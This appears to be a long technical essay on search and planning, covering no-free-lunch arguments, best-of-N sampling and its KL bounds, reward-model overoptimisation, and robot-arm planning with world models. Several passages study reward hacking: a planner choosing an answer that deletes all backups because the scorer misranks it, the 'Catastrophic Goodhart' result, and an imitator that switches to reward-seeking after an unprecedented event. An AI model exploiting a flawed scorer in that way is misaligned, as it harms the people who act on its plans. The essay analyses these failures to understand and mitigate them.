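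Taken literally, the claim that a generic search could serve any objective covers all of these, and the theorem shows that no search can beat chance on average across them. But nearly all of these objectives are just tables of random scores. Storing one such table for the 20-digit lock, at a byte per code, would take a hundred billion gigabytes. Armstrong excluded goals that are too complex for an agent to use, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis seem to have little reason to include them.

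Wolpert and Macready say that no practitioner faces a uniform mixture of problems, and that structure in a problem helps only if the algorithm reflects it. A proposal distribution is meant to reflect that structure. The structure can be quite general. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) criticises the uniform assumption because it implies that, after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a general preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple. So a single set of assumptions could serve a wide range of realistic goals.

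The theorems also don't cover methods such as branch and bound, which discard partial solutions once these clearly score too poorly, and this omission matters a great deal for the lock.

### A lock that clicks

Suppose the lock clicks each time the planner enters a correct digit. The planner tries up to ten digits in the first position, keeps the one that clicks, and moves on to the second. A 20-digit code takes at most 10 × 20 = 200 trials, even if the planner has no learned proposals and tries the digits in an arbitrary order. The same limit applies if the owner changes the code.

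Herbert Simon used the example of a safe in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain how people solve problems that look impossibly large. The safe had ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar would have to try fifty billion billion combinations on average, but only 500 settings if each dial clicked when it reached the correct one.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same thing for a generator that writes random strings of zeros and ones, where the only acceptable string is D zeros. A search that can check only finished strings needs D × 2^D calls to the generator on average, but one that can check after each symbol whether the string can still be completed correctly needs only 2D. For 20 symbols, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

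The difficulty is getting feedback on partial answers, the equivalent of the lock's clicks. Botta and colleagues also show that producing an acceptable string can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is easy. Their example is the knapsack problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. A perfect check on partial answers would make this problem easy, so the check itself must be hard to compute. In practice people train an approximate check, which may be least reliable on unfamiliar partial answers.

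### Other substitutes for good proposals

Simon names two sources of selectivity in problem solving: feedback from the paths one has tried and previous experience with similar problems. Learned proposals are a form of experience. The click provides feedback, which makes the objective graded by giving credit for partial success. Graded objectives can mislead, as with the novelist whose book gets worse before it gets better, but accurate ones replace a great deal of learning.

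A value function can do the same job. Kearns and colleagues note that its estimates can replace the zeros at the leaves of their tree. For the lock, a perfect value function would be equivalent to the click. But a value function applies to only one objective, and knowing its general form is not enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that even when action values are a weighted sum of d known features, finding a good action can take a number of simulator calls exponential in the smaller of d and the horizon.

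If the predictor is a neural network and the objective is smooth, the planner can also use gradients. It can calculate how a small change to each movement would alter the score, and adjust all 140 numbers in the robot-arm example at once. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for research on world models, includes both gradient and sampling planners. According to its documentation, sampling planners need only forward predictions, but often require many candidates because they don't use gradients. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) develops the gradient approach further, adding noise to the optimisation. A gradient would be useless on the silent lock, because the score is zero almost everywhere and no small change improves it.

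A planner can also split the problem into parts. If the lock clicks only after every fifth correct digit, there are four subproblems with 100,000 possibilities each, or 400,000 trials at most. Simon illustrates the benefit with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per part added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Subproblems help only if the planner can tell when it has solved one, and something has to suggest where to divide the task.

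Sometimes different sequences of actions lead to the same state, and a planner that detects this needs to explore that state only once. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a binary tree in which every left turn returns to the starting point. Only 2d distinct nodes remain down to depth d, so even a uniform policy finds a solution quickly. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) uses related methods from robot motion planning to grow a tree of reachable states inside a learned world model and steer it towards regions it has not yet covered.

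### When blind search works

Blind search is adequate when there are few options and few steps. A delivery robot with three junctions to cross and three exits at each has 27 routes to check. Blind search is also adequate when a large share of all plans succeed. If half the paths in a tree lead to a solution, picking paths at random finds one in two attempts on average, however deep the tree is.

Many standard tests for reinforcement learning are easier than their length suggests. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examines a simple strategy that estimates the average reward from taking each available action and then acting at random, and chooses the action with the highest average. This strategy is optimal in many benchmark environments. In others, the planner first has to search a few steps ahead systematically, and the computation required grows exponentially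 only with that number of steps, which the paper calls the effective horizon. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that deep reinforcement learning rarely works where the effective horizon is long.

The two locks are at opposite ends of this scale. If each click earns a point, the right first digit is worth one point more on average than a wrong one, and a few random attempts with each digit will reveal it. On the silent lock, the right first digit followed by random ones succeeds once in 10¹⁹ attempts and a wrong one never does, so the planner would need about 10¹⁹ attempts to detect any difference.

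## Best-of-N sampling: how far selection alone can move a language model

A language model can be the proposal distribution of a very simple planner. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the planner returns the highest-scoring answer. This method, called best-of-N sampling, amounts to random shooting with text instead of routes or arm movements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as a Monte Carlo search (a search by random sampling) for high-scoring output.

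Suppose a company asks a model how to cut its server bill. Most answers recommend smaller machines or a longer contract, which would save a few percent. One answer in a hundred suggests that the nightly backup may be running every hour. The backup is in fact running hourly, and correcting the schedule would halve the bill. The company uses a simulator as the outcome predictor to calculate the saving from each suggestion, and the saving is the objective. The planner finds the backup error if at least one of the N answers mentions it, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 15% for 16 answers, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500.

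Most people who use best-of-N on language models have no simulator, so they usually score answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model combines the predictor and the objective into a single score, which is sometimes wrong.

### The logarithmic bound

However good the scorer is, there is a limit to how far selection can move the model's distribution. Let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the model's own answers that score lower. If scores are continuous, so that no two answers tie, a single answer is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a quantile below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

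N u^(N−1)

A single draw has density 1 everywhere, so this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of answers at quantile u. The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor, weighted by the new probabilities:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N−1) ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln u du = ln N − (N−1)/N

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals −1/N.

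| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence in nats | In bits | Chance of beating one ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 18.49 | 99.9999% |

The final column is N/(N+1) because, if an ordinary answer is added to the N candidates, each of the N+1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the added answer is the best one time in N+1. Going from a thousand answers to a million takes a thousand times as much computing and moves the model by another 6.9 nats.

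The factor N u^(N−1) is largest at u = 1, where it equals N, so selection never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw. The same bound holds for any scorer, and for any other rule that returns one of the N candidates, because an answer can be returned only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw.

A rule that always returned an answer from the top 1/N of the model's distribution would have a divergence of exactly ln N. The divergence for best-of-N sampling is almost one nat less because, for large N, the best answer falls outside the top 1/N about 37% of the time.

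### When the formula is exact

Many papers on language models used ln N − (N−1)/N as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, so it is nearly exact when N²δ is much smaller than 1. This condition roughly means that the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in N draws. It usually holds for long texts, because any particular wording is very improbable.

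The formula often overstates the divergence when answers are short. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. With ten draws, the planner returns 0 only once in 1,024 times on average, and the divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. More draws can't raise the true divergence above ln 2 ≈ 0.693, its value when the planner always returns 1, but the formula keeps growing. With L equally likely answers, the divergence levels off when the number of draws, N, reaches about L. In a test on Google's Gemma 2 model with the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overstated the divergence at around 20 draws.

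In general, if the best answer has probability ε under the original model, the divergence cannot exceed ln(1/ε). Ties also limit the divergence. In the server example, if the scorer only checks whether an answer mentions the backup error and ties are broken at random, selection can move the model by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

The divergence can level off before selection has found the best answer. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five possible answers, where the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence first levels off near ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats, when the planner almost always returns the second-best answer. It rises again at around 10,000 draws, towards 9.2 nats, as the best answer starts to appear. Someone who stopped at 100 draws would probably conclude that the model couldn't produce a better answer.

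### The bits a long plan needs

Choosing among a million answers can make a good answer at most a million times as likely, a gain of about 20 bits. Long plans can need many more bits, as the lock did. Suppose moving a company's payroll to new software takes 100 decisions, and the model makes each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A complete plan is then correct about once in 5 billion attempts, so the search has to supply about 32 bits.

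The model would need to make each decision correctly with probability 0.87 to produce one correct plan per million samples, and with probability 0.93 to produce one per thousand. Drawing a thousand times as many samples therefore makes up for a fairly modest weakness in the proposals, and it makes up for less as plans get longer.

Selecting in stages avoids this limit. In a blockwise version that Beirami and colleagues analyse, the planner draws N continuations of a partial answer, keeps the best one and continues from it. The divergence can grow with every block, up to the number of blocks times (ln N − (N−1)/N). Suppose the payroll plan consists of ten blocks of ten decisions, and the model gets a whole block right about one time in nine. With 50 continuations per block, the planner completes a correct plan about 97% of the time, while generating only as much text as 50 full plans. This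 requires a scorer that can recognise a good unfinished plan.

### Coverage

The payroll example assumes that the decisions are independent and that only one choice is right each time. Real models may not fit these assumptions, so a more general analysis uses coverage, meaning how much probability the model gives to good answers as a group. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) again measures coverage by the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the chance that a sampled answer is optimal. If the average is C, the chance that none of N answers is optimal is at most C/N. With C = 50, for example, sampling 5,000 answers per prompt fails at most 1% of the time. Best-of-N always draws from the same model, so its coverage stays fixed, whereas training on rewards can drive the probability of the best answers close to zero even while the average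 reward rises.

KL divergence can be a poor guide to coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a distribution that does well on the task, using the ratio of each good answer's probability under that distribution to its probability under the model. It proves that best-of-N falls short by roughly the share of good answers for which this ratio exceeds N. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a few very large ratios can dominate it. For example, if one training example in a thousand has some feature, a model that learns from 500 examples without it may give the feature zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, although the model covers 99.9% of cases well.

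The number of samples one would predict from the divergence is often absurd for this reason. In the worst case, best-of-N with a failure rate of ε needs about

N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

samples, which for a divergence of 5 nats and a failure rate of 10% is about 5 × 10²¹. The divergence between whole answers also tends to grow with their length. But when Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task, only the divergence grew with the length of the problem. Coverage didn't get worse, and best-of-N still worked. Length alone therefore does not determine how many bits a plan needs. It matters whether the model's errors accumulate, as in the payroll example, or leave enough probability on plans that work.

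Chen and colleagues assume that the training data include good answers to the task, and they think coverage is unlikely otherwise. This assumption matters when the objective changes. Suppose the company now wants to use less electricity, and only one answer in 50,000 contains a very good idea for doing so. Best-of-N can use the new scoring rule immediately, but sampling 500 answers, which was enough to find the backup error over 99% of the time, will produce the electricity idea only 1% of the time.

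### Why more answers can make the result worse

So far, the scorer in the server example has been reliable. Now suppose one answer in 10,000 recommends deleting all the backups. This would save more money than correcting the schedule, and the simulator doesn't model the risk, so it ranks this answer higher.

| Answers drawn (N) | Planner corrects the schedule | Planner deletes the backups |
| --- | --- | --- |
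| 16 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 460 | 95% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The planner does best at about 460 answers. Beyond that, extra answers mostly help it to find the simulator's mistake.

The same rise and fall occurs with real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers from a small Llama model and selected among them with an open-source reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

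Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this mathematically. Let ε be the scorer's typical error on the model's ordinary answers (the root mean square), and let C measure coverage. For questions with right and wrong answers, C is one over the probability of a right answer. If true scores run from 0 to 1, the average shortfall from the best policy is at most about

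C/N + √(Nε²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The C/N term is the risk of not drawing a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The other term is the cost of the scorer's errors, and it follows from the N-fold rule. Selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, so it can multiply the average squared error by at most N, and the typical error by at most √N. Huang and colleagues show that in bad cases the loss really does grow this fast.

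With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about 100, where each term in the bound is about 0.1. At 10,000 answers the error term reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(Cε²), which is about 0.03 here, so best-of-N can be several times worse than necessary even with the ideal N.

*InferenceTimePessimism*, an alternative to best-of-N sampling, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It computes a cutoff from the scores and is designed not to select answers below it. Above the cutoff, it raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far the score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting limits the increase for any answer, however many samples the planner draws. With the right setting, the method comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit, and its guarantee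 doesn't get worse as N grows.

In practice, the gains depend a lot on the scorer. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method made no difference beyond noise. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Improving the scorer therefore helped far more than improving the selection rule, and many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

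### Whether best-of-N is really suboptimal

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that Huang and colleagues' result depends on measuring success by the average true score. People often evaluate chat models instead by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the scorer by how often it misranks pairs of ordinary answers. On this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler alternative.

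The two results are compatible because a rare answer with a disastrous true score can greatly lower the average but adds only one more loss to the win rate. For a planner whose answers people will act on, the average seems the better measure, because deleting the backups is much worse than recommending a slightly expensive contract. The win rate is probably fine for choosing between two drafts of an email.

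Sriraman and Block agree that too many samples still harm best-of-N. To fix this, they draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. No answer can then become much more than M times as likely, however large N is. In the server example with N = 10,000 and M = 200, the planner picks at random from the best 50 answers. On average, about one of those recommends deleting the backups, so the planner corrects the schedule about 98% of the time, compared with 37% for ordinary best-of-N. However, choosing M is about as hard as choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice when results don't need to keep improving with more samples.

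Yu and colleagues find the limits in *InferenceTimePessimism* too conservative, so they instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts an answer's features poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so the planner lowers its score. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy with 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, the planner did even better when it ignored the reward model's scores and chose the most typical answer, reaching 22.1% with 512 answers. The reward model's scores were evidently so unreliable there that using them made the choice worse.

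### Whether a small divergence means a small effect

A KL divergence of only a few nats from the original model does not guarantee that the resulting change in the world will be small. Developers often use KL divergence to judge how much of the original model's behaviour remains, and Beirami and colleagues say that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its capabilities.

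In the server example, raising the probability of the backup correction from 1% to 50% takes about 1.6 nats. This is less than the table's figure for best-of-16, although best-of-16 would not reach 50% because it does not concentrate efficiently enough on the correction. Always recommending the correction takes 4.6 nats and halves the company's bill. The shift is small because the model already gave the correction a 1% probability. If a model gives 1% to a very effective plan, whether beneficial or harmful, fairly light selection is enough to make that plan its usual answer.

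The N-fold rule protects against plans the model almost never proposes. If the model proposes a plan with probability one in a billion, best-of-1,000 sampling will select it at most once in a million runs. How reassuring this is depends on how well we know the original probabilities, and a few thousand test samples can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

The divergence also depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers, not on how much better one is than another. If the savings from the model's suggestions follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If savings instead vary so widely that each doubling of the amount only halves the chance of exceeding it, the best of 1,000 will typically save about 700 times as much as an ordinary suggestion. The divergence is 5.91 nats in both cases.

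Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove an extreme version of this. If scores have a heavy tail, meaning roughly that very high values are not exceptionally rare, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if an outcome worth a million points has probability 10⁻⁸, raising that probability to 10⁻⁴ adds about 100 points to the average but increases the divergence by less than a thousandth of a nat. With light tails, such as a bell curve's, the gain in the average must shrink to zero as the divergence does.

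Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores under one of these models. A policy that produced the best such string 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the original policy and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. But these tests measured only reward model scores, and the real consequences of plans may have much heavier tails.

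*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about models that learn to imitate people. It studies an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like AIXI, considers all computable explanations of what it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some simple event occurs that never occurred in training, and then predicts actions that seek the highest reward. Because both fit the data so far equally well, the imitator must keep some probability on the reward-seeking version. That probability is lower than the original explanation's by at most a factor of two for each extra bit in the reward-seeking version's program.

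An agent can therefore switch to nearly maximal reward-seeking with a total KL divergence of that many bits, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. More training data hardly raises this divergence, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in practice by training an agent by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that kept it near the Mixtral language model. The agent exploited simple behaviours to which Mixtral still assigned some probability, and the researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

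The theorem does not give the length of the extra program. If it were 2,000 bits long, choosing once among a million answers would supply only about 1% of that. But an agent that takes the best of 16 options at each of 1,000 steps could supply up to about 2,650 bits, at most 2.65 per step.

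## Robot arms that plan with a world model: generic and learned starting points

Best-of-N sampling draws every candidate from the same distribution. Planners for robot arms usually use the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the distribution between rounds, so it can find movements the first round would almost never produce. The starting distribution can be generic or come from a trained policy.

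### The cross-entropy method, step by step

*LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model that learns from camera images, uses these settings:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number in the sequence.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its cost. When the goal is an image, the cost is usually the squared distance between the predicted final scene and the goal, both in the world model's compressed representation.
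3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites, so that it takes on their mean and spread.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the final mean as the plan.

*Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same settings, which amount to 9,000 simulated sequences per decision. The robot then carries out some or all of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

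Suppose the cost falls steadily as one number in the plan rises. The best tenth of samples from a standard Gaussian average about 1.75, so one round of selection moves the mean from 0 to about 1.75. Now suppose the cost depends equally on 50 numbers, as in a plan of 25 two-dimensional movements. The same selection moves the mean of each number by only 1.75/√50 ≈ 0.25. This is one reason the method works poorly in large action spaces, a weakness that *LeWorldModel* acknowledges.

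With a graded objective, the method still beats blind search by a wide margin, because each round builds on the last. On the silent combination lock, all 300 candidates would tie, so the choice of elites would be arbitrary. The method also searches locally, so once the Gaussian has narrowed around a mediocre plan, it rarely finds a better one elsewhere.

### The parts of PILOT

PILOT lets us compare a generic start with a learned one while everything else stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested it on a UR5e, a commercial robot arm, with one fixed camera and four tasks: putting a cup in a bowl, a pencil case in a box, a bowl in a box, and a bowl in another bowl. Each action is four numbers, three for the hand's displacement and one for the gripper. The planner looks only two actions ahead, so each search covers eight numbers.

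The system contains three learned networks. The first is a world model, used for all four tasks and trained on 40 successful demonstrations, ten per task, and the five hours of unstructured play. The second is the policy, π₀, a large pretrained network. The third is Wan, a video model that takes the current image and the written instruction and generates a video of the robot doing the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both π₀ and Wan on the same 40 demonstrations.

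PILOT uses six evenly spaced frames from the video as subgoals. For each frame, the cross-entropy method searches for movements that bring the predicted scene closer to it. After two rounds of planning and acting, the planner moves on to the next frame, whether or not the arm has reached the current one.

PILOT has two sources of proposals. The policy proposes movements, which the search can change. The video model proposes intermediate scenes, but PILOT does not search over alternatives to them. It generates one video at the start of an attempt and follows it on a fixed schedule, so the overall plan for the task is entirely amortised.

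### Results on the real arm

Liu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task with each version of the system.

| Version | Target of the search | Centre of the first Gaussian | Successes in 80 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model alone | Photo of the finished task | Zero | 0 (0%) |
| Policy alone | No search | No search | 11 (13.8%) |
| Subgoals without the policy | Video frames | Zero | 44 (55.0%) |
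| Full PILOT | Video frames | The policy's movements | 55 (68.8%) |

Starting from the policy added 11 successes, eight of them on the pencil case, though there was one fewer on the bowl-in-box task. A difference of 11 in 80 trials is about 1.8 standard errors, which on its own is fairly weak evidence that the policy improves success. The reduction in planning time is clearer. On the bowl-in-bowl task, PILOT reached its highest success rate with about 10 seconds of planning, while the version without the policy needed about 32.

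The subgoals made a much larger difference. To put a cup in a bowl, the gripper first has to move to the cup and grasp it, which can make the scene look less like the photo of the finished task. A planner that looks two steps ahead and chooses actions to match the photo more closely will avoid such detours and end with a similar-looking scene in which the cup is still on the table. With a subgoal that shows the gripper at the cup, moving there improves the match.

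### Subgoals and starting points in simulation

The real-arm experiment left out one combination, a search that starts from the policy but aims at the final image. Liu and colleagues included it in two simulations, Push-T and LIBERO-10. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. LIBERO-10 has ten two-stage tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer.

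| Target | Start of the search | Push-T, medium length | LIBERO-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final image | Generic | 0% | 0% |
| Final image | Policy | 0% | 0% |
| Video frames | Generic | 33% (50 s per decision) | 22% |
| Video frames | Policy | 63% | 60% |
| Frames from an expert's run | Policy | 93% | 88% |
| None: policy acts alone | No search | 33% | 38% |

When the planner's target was the final image, the policy did not improve success on these tasks. On shorter Push-T tasks, the policy helped a little, raising success from 33% to 47%. When the planner had subgoals, the policy raised success on LIBERO-10 by 38 percentage points, to 60%. Removing the subgoals reduced success to zero.

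For this planner, proposed subgoals matter more than proposed actions, but the video model is not necessarily always the more useful network. On LIBERO-10, the policy acting alone did better than the planner with subgoals and a generic start, 38% against 22%. The simulated arm there takes seven numbers per action instead of four, which makes a generic search harder.

Alrasheed and colleagues found the same dependence on nearby targets and showed that better prediction would not remove it. They gave a planner that looks five steps ahead the simulator itself as a perfect predictor. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned world model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so nearly all of the difficulty at that distance came from the scoring and the short lookahead.

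In a separate test on sixteen simulated tasks, planning with the learned world model succeeded 30% of the time with the final image as its target and 76% with subgoals five steps ahead. These subgoals came from an expert's successful run of the same episode, so much of the problem was already solved. Without subgoals, looking thirty steps ahead with the same amount of computing gave 47%, so a longer lookahead can replace some of the help of subgoals.

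The predictor still mattered. When Alrasheed and colleagues ran a similar planner with expert subgoals but an untrained predictor, it succeeded in 0.8% of episodes.

### A poor policy can be a good starting point

Liu and colleagues also trained a Push-T policy on only ten demonstrations. Acting alone, it completed 3.3% of the medium-length tasks. When the planner started its search from this policy, its success rate leveled off at about 48% as planning time increased, compared with about 34% from the generic start, according to curves fitted to the results. With a policy trained on 30 demonstrations, the planner exceeded 60% with 8 seconds per decision, while the generic start reached 33% with 50 seconds.

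When a policy acts alone, its errors accumulate, as in the payroll example. A policy that makes an acceptable decision 90% of the time completes a 25-decision task about 7% of the time. If a search corrects half of the bad decisions, the completion rate rises to 28%. The policy only has to start the search in a region where the search can find the correction.

The cost curves fit this explanation. On identical Push-T problems, both starts had similar costs in the first round, but the search that started from the policy's suggestions needed only four rounds to reach a cost that the generic search reached in ten. Its final cost was 24% lower. Since the generic search also levelled off at a lower success rate, the learned start seems to affect the search's final result as well as its speed.

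This has limits, especially when a planner selects among proposals without refining them. Alrasheed and colleagues used a fine-tuned π₀ to generate eight action sequences at each step and the world model to select one. Success across sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room for improvement, selecting with the learned world model produced 82% of the gain from selecting with a perfect simulator. Selection also raised success on variants of familiar tasks from 25% to 49%. But on tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because there were no good proposals to choose from.

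### Where information about the goal enters

A user of PILOT supplies only a written instruction, which goes to the video model and the policy. Both networks learned from successful demonstrations of the four tasks, so they contain information about those goals before they receive an instruction. The world model receives no instruction, and most of its data come from play, although people played with the objects from the four tasks. Before the search begins, the video model turns the goal into a picture of what the scene should look like shortly.

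The version of the system that plans straight to a photo is the closest to a goal-neutral predictor with a generic search. It could accept a photo of any arrangement of the objects without retraining, and it failed in all 80 trials. This isn't a fair test of the whole idea, because the planner looked only two steps ahead and used a crude measure of distance. But the parts that made PILOT work were the ones that had learned from people pursuing the same goals. For a task without demonstrations, its success would depend on whether the video model could still picture the steps. (How far a policy can serve goals outside its training is a separate question.)

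### Mixing learned and generic candidates

PILOT uses the policy once per decision, to place the first Gaussian. In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models*, Man, Chen and Guo (2026) instead add new learned candidates in every round. Their policy receives the current scene, the goal and the difference between them. On Push-T, it supplies 20 of the 100 candidates in each round, and the Gaussian supplies the rest. The planner picks the elites from all 100, so a good learned candidate pulls the Gaussian towards it.

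| Source of candidates | Push-T | Moving a cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone, no search | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian only | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| 20% policy, 80% Gaussian | 87.1% | 100% |
| Policy only, with the world model choosing | 61.3% | 100% |

The policy hardly needed a planner on the cube task, but on Push-T, relying entirely on the policy was worse than not using it at all. Man and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to how far the objects had to move. The Push-T tests required moving the block about five times as far as in the policy's training examples, while the cube tests required slightly shorter movements than in training. The Gaussian candidates covered the longer pushes that the policy rarely proposed. The researchers chose the 20% share after trying eleven shares on the same test tasks, so the 87.1% result is probably slightly inflated.

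Improving the predictor raised success on Push-T more than adding learned proposals did. With the original LeWorldModel as predictor, learned proposals raised the success rate only from 56.9% to 57.3%. Training the predictor to track physical quantities such as the block's position, and to ignore changes in lighting and colour, raised the rate to 79.4% without learned proposals. Adding them then raised it by less than eight percentage points. A planner can benefit from good proposals only if its predictor and objective score them above worse ones.

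Proposals can also help with goals larger than the ones they were trained for. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes a planner that combines separately trained skills, such as picking up a block or pulling it closer with a hook. Another planner supplies the order of the skills, and the search must find four numbers for each skill. It scores a plan by multiplying the skills' estimated chances of success, so it will choose an awkward grasp if that makes the next skill easier.

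In tests where the planner had to choose 16 numbers and had 1,000 samples, the cross-entropy method started from the skill policies nearly matched a planner that used the true simulator. It did poorly when started from uniform sampling. The policies had never trained on the long tasks, but they also did well in these tests when run greedily, without planning. Agia takes this as a sign that the tasks were fairly easy.

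### Replacing the search with a trained network

Du and colleagues replace the search over candidate plans with a network trained to output the next movement from the current scene and a goal image. During training, any later frame in a recording can serve as the goal, because the recorded movement led towards it. To plan, the network outputs a movement, the world model predicts the result, and the network outputs the next movement from there. This repeats until the plan has five steps.

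Averaged over three tasks, the network succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the cross-entropy method with the same world model. The network was also 2 to 16 times faster than LeWorldModel with its usual search. The search may still have been good at minimising the distance to the goal in the compressed representation, but that distance can be misleading. The network learned instead from routes that had reached their goals.

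*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) also replaces the cross-entropy method with a network of this kind, trained on top of a finished world model. *LeFlow* (2026) keeps a small amount of selection. A generator proposes paths through intermediate states, and the world model checks which of them the robot could follow. This cut planning time by roughly a factor of ten and improved success on four benchmarks. The check by the world model was essential. Proposing paths also worked better than proposing actions directly, which is consistent with the importance of subgoals in PILOT.

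A planner can also keep the generic starting point and learn how to search. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), every plan starts as a row of zeros. A network then improves the plan repeatedly, using only a learned value function and its gradient as information about the task. The method needs 9 simulated sequences per decision instead of 9,000. On the cube task it succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the cross-entropy method with the same value function. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task, because many cubes start close enough to their goals. The network needs retraining for each world model and each distance to the goal.

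The value function was useful even without the learned search. In one test, the agent must get from one room to another through a doorway, and the shortest route may lead away from the goal at first. With goals 100 steps away, the ordinary cross-entropy method succeeded 13.3% of the time when it used distance to the goal and 73.0% when it used the learned value. The value function rewards a detour, much as a subgoal does. But on Reacher, a task with a simple two-jointed arm, it lowered success from 98.7% to 88.0%.

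### When a generic start is enough

The Reacher result shows that a generic search with a simple distance can come close to solving a task. Man and colleagues likewise reached 97% on a navigation task using only Gaussian candidates. When the available recordings are poor, a generic start can be much better than a policy. The Reacher recordings come from almost random movements, and a policy that imitated those recordings succeeded 1% of the time on average in tests by Du and colleagues. DINO-WM, a world model that uses a generic search, averaged 79%.

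Some apparent failures of generic search come from a badly chosen Gaussian. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied planners whose world models read actions in blocks of five. The standard search draws the five movements independently, so they largely cancel out, and their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. In the Push-T recordings, the standard deviation of this average is 0.89, because people tend to keep pushing in the same direction. The average of a randomly drawn block is 0.89 or more from zero along a given axis only about 5% of the time.

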